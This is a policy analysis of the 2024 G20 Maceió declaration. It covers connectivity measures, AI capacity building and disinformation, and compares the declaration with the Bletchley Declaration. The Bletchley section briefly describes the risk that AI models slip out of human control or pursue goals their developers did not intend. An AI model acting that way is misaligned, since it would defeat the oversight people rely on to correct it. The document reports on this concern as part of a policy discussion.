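Gender is the clearest example of why the choice of measure matters. In Brazil, 88% of women and 82% of men used the internet in 2025, but in 2023 only 17% of women had meaningful connectivity, compared with 28% of men. In paragraph 4, the G20 ministers reaffirm a promise to halve the gender digital divide by 2030, but they don't specify there which measure they mean. Globally, 74% of women and 79% of men are online. A government could close this kind of gap in internet use and still leave women with worse connections and devices than men.

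### Whether G20 members have adopted the indicators

The ministers recommended that countries adopt the framework but did not ask anyone to report whether they had, which makes adoption hard to trace. In paragraph 26, they welcomed South Africa's plans for more work on connectivity during its presidency but did not mention the indicators.

Many countries already collected some of this information before Maceió. In March 2022 the ITU had recent data on household internet access for 130 economies, on daily use for 61, and on smartphone ownership for 22. A government that publishes figures on household access today may be continuing an earlier practice. New figures on the rarer indicators would be better evidence that the guidelines had some effect.

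Brazil is a partial example. Cetic.br still publishes its meaningful connectivity score, but it designed the score before the declaration, and the 2025 version still leaves out skills and security.

### Does better connectivity narrow the AI divide?

The ministers never argue that progress on connectivity would bring progress on AI. The closest they come is a mention of "physical and digital infrastructure" in annex 4. They do make such a link for disinformation in annex 3, which lists meaningful connectivity among the ways to make societies more resilient.

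People who are offline obviously can't use an online chatbot. It is harder to tell whether a better connection makes a difference to people who already have one.

In 2025, 32% of Brazil's internet users, about 50 million people, had used generative AI, according to Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025). The share was 69% in class A and 16% in classes D and E. Everyone in that comparison was online, so lack of internet access can't explain the gap. Data limits are one possible cause. About 64 million Brazilians ran out of mobile data at least once in three months, and 41% of them could then use only certain apps, such as ones whose sponsors cover the data.

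But rich and poor Brazilians differ in much more than their connections. Education divides AI users almost as sharply as class does, with 59% of internet users who went to university using AI against 17% of those with only elementary schooling. The survey also asked non-users for their reasons, and they could give several:

- 76% had no interest or no need;
- 63% worried about security or privacy;
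- 58% lacked the skill;
- 52% did not know that such tools existed.

Cetic.br's list of reasons did not include cost or slow connections, so the survey may have missed them, but only 1% gave some other reason.

Children's use of AI suggests that connection quality is not decisive. Only 16% of Brazilians aged 10 to 15 were meaningfully connected in 2023, a smaller share than in the population as a whole, yet 40% of internet users in that age group had used AI by 2025, an above-average share. Many presumably used it for homework, on a phone.

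The 50 million AI users are about 27% of Brazilians aged 10 and over, while 20% of that population is meaningfully connected. Even if every meaningfully connected person used AI, about 13 million AI users would still score below 7 points. Microsoft's lower estimate of AI use in Brazil would not support this conclusion, but Cetic.br's two figures come from the same survey. A text conversation with a chatbot needs little data and no computer.

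Better connectivity may matter more for what people do with AI than for whether they try it. Barbosa and Castello found that messaging and social media use varied little with connectivity score, while banking, using public services and studying alone varied a lot. Asking a chatbot casual questions resembles messaging. Using AI to write software or run a small firm's accounts is closer to banking or studying, and much easier on a computer. Cetic.br could test this, since its 2025 survey covered both connectivity and AI, but the results it presented break down AI use by class, education and age, not by connectivity score.

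On this evidence, people need to be online to use AI, but once they are, skills probably do at least as much as faster networks to spread its use. Paragraph 6, where the ministers call digital skills essential, may therefore be more relevant to AI than the rest of the connectivity theme.

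## AI capacity: what developing countries were offered

The Maceió declaration also lists skills among the things developing countries need to build AI, rather than only use it. In paragraph 21, the G20 wants these countries to gain technical expertise, harness "data and compute resources", and get more out of open-source technologies and open data. Annex 4 adds research, institutions and "a dynamic business sector". AI capacity means having all of these, and capacity building means helping countries get them.

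The items on the list depend on one another. Chips are not much use without data, and neither is much use without engineers. To build a model that could answer farmers' questions in Makhuwa, one of its main languages, Mozambique would need recordings and texts in Makhuwa, an open model to start from, chips to adapt and run the model, and engineers to do the work. It would also need a university group to test the answers and a public body to decide who may use the farmers' data.

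### "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms"

The ministers "call for the promotion of inclusive international cooperation" to help countries build capacity. They mention joint research and "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing, on mutually agreed terms". Technology transfer means passing on the ability to make or adapt something, through designs, software, patents or know-how, rather than selling the finished product.

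"Voluntary" means that the owner of a technology can refuse to share it, and no government promises to force it to. The word also rules out requiring foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of entering a market, which the United States has long accused China of doing.

The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" means that buyers cannot expect a discount. A licence at the full commercial price meets those terms, even if it forbids the buyer to modify the software. If the two sides can't agree on a price, there is no transfer, and no one has broken a commitment made at Maceió.

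The qualifiers "voluntary" and "mutually agreed terms" overlap, but only "voluntary" rules out forced partnerships. A company that had no real choice about taking a local partner could still negotiate terms with that partner.

The start of the sentence weakens it further, because the ministers call for the *promotion* of cooperation rather than for cooperation itself, and they don't say who should promote it.

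The ministers did not offer to pay for licences, publish the models that their governments fund, or let researchers from poorer countries use public supercomputers. Governments could do all of this within the qualifiers, since it would be voluntary and on agreed terms. The qualifiers themselves are reasonable, because companies own most of the technology and governments can't promise to give away what isn't theirs.

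Open-source software largely avoids the problem because its owner gives everyone permission in advance. It may therefore be the most useful item in paragraph 21 for a country with little money, although someone still has to pay for the chips to run it.

### Where the wording came from

The ministers took much of paragraph 21 from one of the two UN General Assembly resolutions they acknowledge in paragraph 18. The United States led work on *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and China led work on *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

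| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| First sponsors | 55, including Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom | 28, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Cuba |
| Brazil's role | Sponsor from the start | Joined later, as did the United States |
| Main subject | Safe AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries |
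| Safety | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, monitoring of risks | A general statement that AI should be safe |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Money | Calls on states to mobilise financing "urgently" | Encourages more financing, without a figure |

Only four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were among the first sponsors of both the US and Chinese resolutions on AI. But the UN General Assembly's final list of sponsors for the Chinese resolution includes 16 of the 19 countries in the G20, all except Argentina, India and Mexico. Both resolutions are non-binding and passed by consensus, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called them complementary. Brazil could therefore support both without siding with either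 the United States or China.

The China-led resolution has some practical ideas that the American one lacks, such as voluntary joint research laboratories and training centres. It also calls for the UN Secretary-General to report to the Assembly session that began in September 2025 on the difficulties developing countries face.

The Maceió text follows the American resolution most closely. It takes almost word for word the resolution's aim of helping developing countries to "effectively participate in the development, deployment and use" of AI, as well as its line about expertise, data and compute.

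The G20 ministers at Maceió copied only some of the UN's language. In March the General Assembly had called on states to "provide assistance to developing countries", including through technical assistance and financing. The ministers left out both. They also described technology transfer as "voluntary", which neither UN resolution does. The G20's offer to developing countries was therefore weaker than what its members had accepted at the UN months before.

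### What annex 4 found and recommended

Annex 4 begins with seven findings about G20 members and invited countries:

- most are setting up institutions and rules for AI;
- there are "important gaps" in the deployment of AI resources for sustainable development;
- spending on research is substantial, but few countries can say how much they spend;
- some produce far more AI publications and patents than others;
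- safe, secure and trustworthy AI is becoming a cornerstone of national strategies;
- most are teaching digital skills and bringing AI into secondary and higher education;
- more countries need policies on the gender gap and on AI's relationship with the environment.

These findings come from the G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which Brazil's science ministry and UNESCO wrote. Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries responded. The guests were Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay, all high-income economies. This is a poor sample for a document about countries that lack capacity, because most of the countries with the least capacity were not asked.

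The annex then makes three recommendations, on cooperation, capacity and governance. The toolkit has the same three in stronger language.

| Subject | In the toolkit | In annex 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | G20 members should give priority to common guidelines | "Enhancing exchanges on policies" |
| Capacity | "Substantial investments", and fair access to "datasets and computing power" | "Investments in technology", and better "AI-related resources" |
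| Governance | Rules that let countries "independently manage" their AI infrastructure | "Agile innovation-friendly" policies that promote "empowerment" |

The toolkit's recommendations urge or encourage G20 members to act. The annex does not assign its recommendations to anyone. They start with verbs that have no subject, such as "enhancing", "strengthening" and "developing".

The annex is also vaguer than the toolkit about what countries lack. The toolkit identifies gaps in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity, while annex 4 never mentions computing power. The toolkit describes "concentrated markets" in which a few large corporations and countries control the key resources. The annex states only that "not all countries have access" to them. It also omits "AI autonomy", the toolkit's term for a country's ability to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and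 businesses.

The most likely reason is that the annex had to be welcomed by the other governments and the toolkit did not. If so, Brazil did want stronger language about computing power and corporate concentration but gave it up in the negotiations. This remains a guess without the earlier drafts.

### The toolkit and the public services report

The toolkit is one of two practical products of Brazil's AI work in the G20. A government first completes a questionnaire adapted from UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, then adds statistics from bodies such as the ITU, the OECD and the World Bank. This produces a profile of the country in six areas: national policy, infrastructure, research and education, law, society and culture, and the workforce. Officials can compare the profile with those of other countries and look for practices to copy.

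The toolkit was designed not to rank governments, which probably made them more willing to answer but also means that none of them looks bad.

Much of the toolkit consists of governments' descriptions of themselves, and some of it was soon out of date. According to the toolkit, 15 of the 17 members had a national AI strategy and the other two were working on one. The entry for the United States is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked four months after the toolkit came out. Having a strategy is also weak evidence of capacity, since writing one costs far less than building a data centre.

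The second product is about governments' own use of AI. In paragraph 22, the ministers acknowledge one another's efforts to improve public services with AI and credit the G20's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024) with presenting "relevant opportunities and challenges". Its 23 respondents were 17 G20 members, including the African Union, and six guests. India and South Africa were not among them.

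The report found that many governments already use chatbots, virtual assistants, facial recognition and machine learning. They manage these tools mainly by writing guidelines and running small trials before wider use. Progress is "fundamentally uneven", and few countries have thorough ways of checking whether AI harms marginalised groups. Most have no public body to carry out a public-sector AI strategy. Poorer countries have further problems, including higher costs and specialists who leave for better jobs abroad.

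The mapping report was not meant to evaluate individual applications. A health ministry could learn from it that other governments use chatbots, but not whether patients got better answers, which it would need to know before buying one.

There is little sign that any government has used either product since, though a ministry could consult them without announcing it. Whittaker summarised the mapping report for the British law firm Burges Salmon in *AI and Public Services*. Staff at the research centre Cetic.br worked on both products. Its *Other publications Artificial Intelligence* shows that the centre published them on its site in December 2024 and then moved on to studies of small firms in the BRICS and Mercosur countries.

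UNESCO's original method is much more widely used than the G20 version. Three days after the Maceió meeting, UNESCO (2024) reported that more than 60 countries were applying it, with assessments under way in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, and complete in Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Governments already had a well-supported way to assess their readiness, and the G20 version mainly added some data on how technology and skills are distributed.

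A year later, the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, launched its own AI readiness framework at the G20 digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town, according to Cyprus Mail's *DCO unveils AI-REAL toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025). The framework added to the tools countries already had for measuring gaps in their AI capacity.

### What Brazil planned for itself

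In July 2024, two months before the Maceió declaration, the Brazilian government launched a national AI plan, "AI for the Good of All", which includes what paragraph 21 and annex 4 lack.

| | Paragraph 21 and annex 4 | Brazil's AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None | About R$23 billion |
| Targets | None | Include one of the world's five fastest supercomputers and AI training for 115,000 civil servants |
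| Deadline | None | 2028 for the plan, 2026 for the training |
| Body responsible | None | A working group led by the science ministry |
| Check on progress | None | An annual report |

The plan's R$23 billion is about €3.9 billion at the August 2026 exchange rate. More than half of it (R$12.7 billion) is credit that companies have to repay, according to *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the science ministry's slides on the plan. Another R$2.9 billion depends on each year's federal budget. The largest share by purpose, R$13.8 billion, is for business innovation, while infrastructure and AI development get R$5.8 billion.

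Progress has been mixed. In *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a ministry presentation from August 2025, Valadares reported that the government had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions and intended to launch another 48% by the end of the year. It had created seven new AI research institutes, beating its target of four, but had trained only 12,000 of the planned 115,000 civil servants. State lenders had paid out R$5.7 billion to business AI projects.

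Some of this spending might have happened without a plan. For example, the ministry counts 808 AI research projects as progress, but they are the AI-related part of two general funding schemes.

The plan promised a supercomputer in the world's top five, and LNCC's *Final Version*, a notice from Brazil's national computing laboratory, repeats that promise. An upgrade in November 2024 brought the laboratory's existing supercomputer, Santos Dumont, to 107th place. In August 2026, two years into the plan, the government had yet to buy the new machine but announced a R$2.2 billion package that includes around R$1 billion for it, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026).

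R$1 billion is about €170 million. At roughly €25,000 per chip, the whole sum would buy fewer than 7,000 H100s, or about 0.04% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. This is a rough calculation, and newer chips give more computing power for the money, but it shows how far a large middle-income country is from the leaders even when it spends seriously on AI. Most developing countries have much smaller budgets than Brazil and would depend far more on outside help.

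### Proposals that went further

During Brazil's presidency, two think tanks, Brazil's Igarapé Institute and New America in the United States, proposed a way to provide some of that help. The Igarapé Institute's *New Brief Urges G20 to Bridge the Growing AI Governance Divide* summarises three requests to the G20: negotiate a statement on AI governance that reflects the priorities of the Global South, convene digital ministers to discuss policy, and create an "Equitable AI Development Forum".

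The forum was the new idea. Under the full brief, which T20 Brasil published, it would at least let countries invest together in shared datasets and in the compute to train and run models. It could also connect universities, help governments attract talent from their diasporas, and bring in private companies. The brief bases its plan for pooling resources on Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Gavi combines many donors' money with many countries' demand, which gives it far more bargaining power than any one of those countries would have.

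Vaccines are an imperfect comparison because a vaccinated child stays protected for years, whereas AI chips become outdated quickly and use a lot of electricity, so donors would have to keep paying. Poor countries would also have to bid against the world's richest companies for chips. A joint fund could hardly pay for frontier models, but it could reasonably buy enough compute for universities to adapt open models, and shared datasets would be cheaper still.

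Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of the London School of Economics also proposed a "dedicated fund" in *Shaping an inclusive digital future* (2024). They divide AI adoption into access, integration and operation. They argue that international talks concentrate on rules for operation, which mostly concern rich countries, when many poorer ones still lack the power supply and data centres needed for access. The fund would pay for that infrastructure, but they don't suggest how large it should be or who should contribute. They were writing for the leaders' summit in Rio, so the proposal came too late for Maceió.

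Civil society groups asked for aid money too, in the São Luís Declaration.

Brazil and its partners more or less fulfilled Igarapé's first two requests, since the ministers met and issued a statement. They did not take up its request for a forum, the only one that would have needed a budget.

### Was weak wording the price of consensus?

Defenders of paragraph 21 could argue that the declaration required consensus and that digital ministers don't control aid budgets. If Brazil had insisted on a fund or compulsory technology transfer, at least one rich member would probably have refused, and there might have been no declaration. Instead, the United States, China and the other members accepted that developing countries need compute as well as training, and later presidencies can build on that.

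Critics could argue that paragraph 21 changed nothing, and the record so far mostly supports them. It is hard to name a dataset, research partnership or chip that a developing country has because of it. By the time the ministers met, UNESCO's assessments were under way, the General Assembly had passed both resolutions, and Brazil had launched its plan.

The need for consensus explains the word "voluntary" better than it explains the missing numbers. A non-binding text can still be specific. Nobody can enforce the 2030 target for the gender digital divide, for example, but it has a figure and a date. Igarapé's proposals didn't depend on binding rules either, since its brief says the proposed governance standards "need not be binding" and countries would have joined the forum by choice.

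The members had just accepted a call for financing at the UN, but the G20 text didn't include one. One explanation is that a call from 193 countries doesn't oblige any particular country to pay. The G20 includes most of the large donors, so the same sentence there would have looked like a promise of money. If that is the reason, the rich members supported help for developing countries only as long as they weren't clearly responsible for providing it.

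A request for a progress report would have been much easier to accept. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General for one "within existing resources", in a resolution that the United States and China both sponsored. The ministers could have asked UNESCO to report to South Africa's presidency a year later on which countries had used the toolkit and what they still lacked.

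## Disinformation and bias: the AI risks the declaration names

The ministers promised developing countries little help with AI, but they asked more of the people who build and run it. Their strictest demands are in the section on disinformation, paragraphs 12 to 16, rather than in the section on AI. Together, the two sections and their annexes name four main harms from AI:

| Harm | Where | Wording |
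|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and hate speech | 12 | New technologies "such as artificial intelligence" have affected their speed, scale and reach |
| Bias and discrimination | 15, 20, annex 4 | AI could "reproduce and exacerbate societal biases" |
| Loss of privacy | 15, 19, annex 4 | AI should comply with laws on privacy and personal data |
| Wider digital divides | 21, annex 4 | A "potential risk", noted "with concern" |

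The list does not include misuse of the most capable models to cause mass harm, or loss of human control over them.

The ministers are most certain about disinformation. They state as fact that new technologies have "dramatically impacted" its spread, but say only that AI might widen the digital divides. They give no evidence for either claim. In paragraph 13, Brazil thanks UNESCO for contributing to an effort to "better assess the global extent" of disinformation, so its extent was evidently still uncertain.

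### What information integrity means

In paragraph 13, the G20 defines information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem giving people "reliable, diverse, accurate information and knowledge" in good time. It is a property of the whole system people learn from, including news media, schools, social networks and search engines.

Fighting false content is a narrower task, which involves finding false posts and then deleting, labeling or correcting them. Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and a post falsely claims that the dam has burst. Removing the post deals with that problem. But if the local newspaper has closed and the official warning arrives a day late, people are still in danger even though there is no false post to remove. The town also falls short of the definition if its only source is a state broadcaster, even an accurate one, because the information isn't diverse.

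A policy brief from the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) describes information integrity as a positive aim, a space where trustworthy information can circulate. It also reports that some scholars think the idea comes from the Global North and fits other societies poorly. Another criticism it reports is that the idea may sideline what researchers already know about regulating platforms. This is a fair worry about the Maceió text, since a government can pay for media literacy classes, call that information integrity and leave the platforms unregulated.

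### Why Brazil wanted it in the declaration

Information integrity was still a new idea in May 2024, and a columnist who had attended the working group's event on it in São Paulo found it hard to define. The column, Agência Pública's *In the G20, Brazil lists “information integrity” as a principle* (2024), described Brazil as trying to put itself at the centre of the international debate.

Brazil also had domestic reasons for focusing on disinformation. According to AP's *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*, the Maceió meeting followed a Supreme Court justice's ban on the social network X in Brazil. X had resisted orders to block users, mostly far-right activists accused of undermining Brazilian democracy. The ban and the choice of theme both came from concern about platforms and democracy, but the ban didn't prompt the theme, because Brazil had put information integrity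 on the working group's agenda months earlier.

The G20 is mainly an economic forum, so Brazil also needed an economic argument. In a background report for the working group, *Possible approaches to Information Integrity*, Gillwald, Berger and Orembo (2024) cited the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that economies and public health depend on information integrity. The theme's title pairs information integrity with "trust in the digital economy", and the ministers warn of damage to "economic prosperity" as well as to democratic processes. Brazil also contributed to the research through Brant and his staff, who worked with the researchers on the companion report, UNESCO's *Mapping the Information Integrity Debate* (2024).

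Brazil did not get everything it wanted on business models. According to Santos, the working group's issue note had raised the "negative externalities of digital platforms business models", meaning the harm to others from how these companies make money. Paragraph 12 replaced this with "a variety of economic incentives in the digital domain", which does not single out platforms.

Brant told AP that the G20 had never before recognised the problem of disinformation or called for transparency and accountability from platforms. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The artificial intelligence race and the first international treaty on AI* claims only that this was the first time a declaration from the digital economy working group had mentioned the fight against disinformation. This narrower claim is safer, but it describes a more modest achievement, since there had been only a handful of such declarations.

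### What paragraph 15 asks of AI

In paragraph 15, the ministers write that AI in "information ecosystems" should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight". They leave the terms undefined. In ordinary use, a system is auditable if outsiders can check how it works, and accountable if someone has to answer for what it does. The ministers apply this "especially" to AI with three uses:

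- personalising content, as when a social network picks the posts each user sees;
- moderating content, as when a filter removes or hides posts;
- generating content, as chatbots and image generators do.

Paragraph 15 does not cover AI used outside information ecosystems, such as when a bank uses it to refuse loans or a police force uses it to pick out suspects. The paragraph may apply to a general-purpose model when it is used to summarise the news but not when it is used to sort job applications.

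Despite this limit, AP reported the demands as guidelines for developing AI in general. The AI section has nothing as strict, and the terms "auditable" and "human oversight" appear nowhere else in the declaration. The AI section addresses some of the same concerns only indirectly, by reaffirming the G20's 2019 principles, which include accountability.

It is unclear why the ministers did not extend the demands to all AI. Mielli told AP that countries including China and the United States had raised disagreements about AI, but declined to give details. Perhaps they rejected stricter wording for the AI section, or perhaps nobody proposed it.

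### Labels and records of origin

The ministers also believe that "content authentication and provenance mechanisms" may help people identify AI-generated content. Provenance is a record of where a picture, video or text came from. A camera or an AI tool can attach a signed record to each file, which other software can read. Another method is to hide a watermark in the content itself.

Labels showing how content was made may help, but people can remove an attached record by taking a screenshot, and those who want to deceive can use tools that add no label. A missing label therefore proves very little. Even a correct label shows only how the content was made, so a genuine photograph of a flood can still mislead if it carries the wrong date.

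### Bias

Bias is the only harm that the ministers seek to prevent across all kinds of AI. In paragraph 20, they aim to avoid "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" throughout a system's life cycle. In paragraph 15, they also call it important to "effectively mitigate biases", especially those that affect people in vulnerable situations, but there they are referring to information systems.

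Mielli made the same point in broader terms in Maceió. As G20 Brasil reported, she wanted AI that does not "replicate prejudice and discrimination".

The only remedy in paragraph 20 is "varied and representative datasets". These help when a system fails because its training data had too few examples, such as recordings of a regional accent for a speech recogniser, but they help less when the data accurately record unfair decisions. A company could train a hiring model on applicants from every region and race in Brazil, and the model would still learn the preferences of the managers who had chosen among them. Finding this bias requires testing the model's results for different groups, which the ministers don't ask for.

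### Access for researchers

Annex 3 has the most practical ideas in this part of the declaration. It lists "possible approaches for governments" under five headings: resilience, sources of content, transparency, governance and incentives. The ministers encourage countries to promote information integrity using these approaches but do not require any particular measure.

One of the measures is support for independent researchers' access to data from platforms and AI systems. Outsiders can see a false post, but they usually can't see how many people an algorithm showed it to, or whether a chatbot gives its millions of users worse answers in Portuguese than in English. Without such data, they largely have to trust the company's account, and it would be hard to check whether a system met the demands in paragraph 15.

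The measure has a large exception for "confidential information, including industrial secrets". Companies have good reasons to protect some secrets, but they could claim that almost anything about a recommendation algorithm or a model's training data is confidential. The annex does not suggest who should settle disputes over what qualifies.

Annex 3 also encourages companies to publish human rights checks on their products, with particular attention to children. Under governance, it mentions "regulatory, co-regulatory and self-regulatory measures" for platforms and AI systems. Governments that favour binding law and those that prefer to leave companies alone can therefore both claim to follow it.

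### The free-expression objection

A government that promotes "reliable" and "accurate" information has to decide which information qualifies, and it may exclude what its critics say. Best Bits, a network of civil society groups, cites the standard in human rights law that free expression is not limited to "correct statements" and that general bans on "false news" are too vague to be lawful.

People who raise this objection may still think disinformation is harmful. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, shared the UN's concern about it when commenting on a proposed code of conduct for platforms, but its examples included state-led campaigns. Some of the governments that would promote information integrity may be among those damaging it.

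One reply, from the Centre for Law and Democracy (2024), is that disinformation campaigns violate the public's right to seek and receive information, which is part of free expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This is a good argument against governments that run such campaigns, since the treaty binds them directly. It is a much weaker argument for acting against a private person who repeats a false rumour.

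The drafters could also have included free expression in the definition, as the United Nations (2024) did three months before Maceió. Its Global Principles for Information Integrity describe a system where "freedom of expression is fully enjoyed". The G20 relied on separate safeguards instead. Under paragraph 14, measures should be consistent with international law and protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The phrase "freedom of expression" appears only once in the declaration, in the last sentence of annex 3.

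The strength of these safeguards depends on how far a government respects them. Paragraph 14 also defers to "applicable legal frameworks", which in some G20 countries include harsh laws on speech. Still, most of the measures in annex 3 are things like media literacy, support for journalism and openness about algorithms, and none explicitly calls for deleting posts or punishing authors. A government that wanted to justify censorship would probably cite the vague item about regulation.

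### The climate information initiative

Brazil first announced the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change in 2024 at the working group's event on disinformation, as the ministers record in paragraph 16. It announced the initiative again that November at the leaders' summit in Rio, with the UN and UNESCO as partners. Chile, Denmark, France, Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom were the first other countries to join, according to the United Nations' *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change*.

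Its concept note, the Brazilian Presidency's *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change* (2025), applies the idea in paragraph 13 to research. It criticizes studies of disinformation for concentrating on the Global North and for mostly examining the content while neglecting who pays for it, who spreads it and how technology companies work. The note proposes a fund, run by UNESCO, that would spend 45% of its money on research, 30% on responses to disinformation and 25% on the UN's climate communications.

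Brazil put $1 million into the fund, which received 447 proposals from almost 100 countries, according to UNRIC's *COP30*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Split equally, Brazil's money would have given each proposal about $2,200. One project that the initiative supports will map how climate disinformation spreads in Africa and who drives it, then use the findings to train fact-checkers, according to the African digital policy group CIPESA.

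In November 2025, at the COP30 climate conference in Belém, the initiative launched its *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change*. Thirteen countries signed at first, only four of them G20 members (Brazil, Canada, France and Germany). They asked governments to call on technology companies to assess whether the design of their platforms undermines climate information, and to give researchers access to data. By COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, 29 countries and the European Union had signed, according to IANS's *COP31* (2026). Germany also pledged €2 million to the fund.

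At Antalya, the initiative asked AI companies to assess how their systems affect the integrity of climate information, publish the findings, and disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026). These requests are voluntary, but they are more specific than paragraph 15, since anyone can check whether a company has published an assessment. They also cover unintentional errors by chatbots, which labeling text as AI-generated would not correct.

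The initiative could grow because countries joined it one at a time. Information integrity met more resistance in the climate negotiations, where each text needs general agreement. The COP30 decision was the first in the climate talks to include it. A year later Saudi Arabia, which had accepted paragraph 13 at Maceió, wanted the term kept in brackets, as not yet agreed, wherever it appeared in a text on education and public information. The Holy See objected that the term was vague. Fabre (2026), in *COP31*, a campaign group's account from the conference, adds that the Arab Group blocked any mention of disinformation in a separate text on climate research.

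Lazzeri (2026) wrote in *The only point of no return we wanted to reach* that a 16 November draft of the conference's main decision included protection for scientists and journalists. She concluded that there was "no going back" on climate information integrity. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the talks ended days later without agreement on that decision.

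## Frontier and catastrophic risk: the Maceió and Bletchley texts compared

The Bletchley Declaration warns that people could misuse the most capable AI models or lose control of them. The Maceió declaration mentions neither harm. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley text on 1 November 2023, ten months before the Maceió meeting. They included 15 of the G20's 19 member countries, among them Brazil, China and the United States. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa did not take part.

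### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

Britain called the summit to work out next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also covers some narrow systems that could cause harm, which might include a model that can only design proteins.

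The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means the day on which someone reads the text, a model stops being frontier AI as soon as better ones appear, even though its abilities haven't changed. If it means November 2023, small open models such as OLMo 3.1 Think probably now count as frontier AI. People normally use the term in the first sense, so a dangerous ability can fall outside the category just as it spreads to ordinary models and more people gain access to it.

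The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of danger: "intentional misuse", as when someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A model is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it want it to do. A model can be misused even when it works perfectly, while a failure of control can cause harm that nobody wanted. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore helps with misuse but does little about a model that is pursuing the wrong goal on its own.

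The Bletchley Declaration attributes its concern about frontier models to the fact that their abilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This explains why so much of the declaration is about research and testing.

The Bletchley signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The evidence on cybersecurity has grown a lot since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research published before December 2025, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

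In its strongest sentence, the Bletchley Declaration states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not define "catastrophic", give the likelihood of such harm, or use the word "existential". "Catastrophic" is broad enough to cover an engineered pandemic that kills millions of people, and using it meant the governments did not have to agree on whether AI could end humanity.

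The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. It also encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

The governments' main commitments were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies based on those risks, including tools for safety testing and more expertise within government. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

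None of this is binding. The declaration sets no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release and creates no body to check a company's tests. The word "appropriate" appears nine times, usually where a government wanted some flexibility. The Bletchley text is stronger than the Maceió text on this subject because it identifies the danger, which gave later meetings something specific to work on.

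### The two texts side by side

| | Bletchley Declaration | Maceió declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; more briefly, bias and privacy | Disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, wider digital divides |
| Systems covered | Mainly frontier AI | AI in general, with stricter wording for AI in information ecosystems |
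| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | None in the AI section; elsewhere, AI in information ecosystems should be auditable and accountable |
| Testing | Safety tests by developers, and testing tools for governments | None |
| Scientific work | A research network on frontier AI safety | Joint research to help countries build capacity |
| Development aims | One sentence on the digital divide and capacity building | The main subject of the AI section |
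| Documents cited | The UN's Sustainable Development Goals | The same goals, the G20's and UNESCO's AI principles, the New Delhi declaration, two UN resolutions and others |

The Bletchley Declaration names no earlier agreement on AI, while the Maceió declaration names several. Paragraph 18 of the Maceió text, an obvious place to mention Bletchley, acknowledges "ongoing international efforts and initiatives on AI" but mentions only the work of the United Nations.

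The two texts do have some language in common. Both groups of governments wanted AI to be "human-centric" and to work "for good and for all", and both deferred to "applicable legal frameworks". The difference shows up in the words for severe danger:

| Word | Times in Bletchley | Times in Maceió, with annexes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 1 | 1 |
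| Misuse | 2 | 0 |
| Testing | 2 | 0 |
| Biotechnology | 1 | 0 |

The single "alignment" at Maceió is in annex 2, and it refers to the alignment of technical standards for digital identity.

The ministers did not describe the same dangers in other terms that a word count would miss. The closest passage is in annex 4, which warns that without "suitable guardrails" AI could worsen societal biases, economic inequalities and digital divides, "among others". Later in the annex, the G20 presidency gives examples of the risks it has in mind: personal data protection, privacy, consumer protection and data governance. "Among others" could include engineered pandemics, but nothing in the annex suggests that it does.

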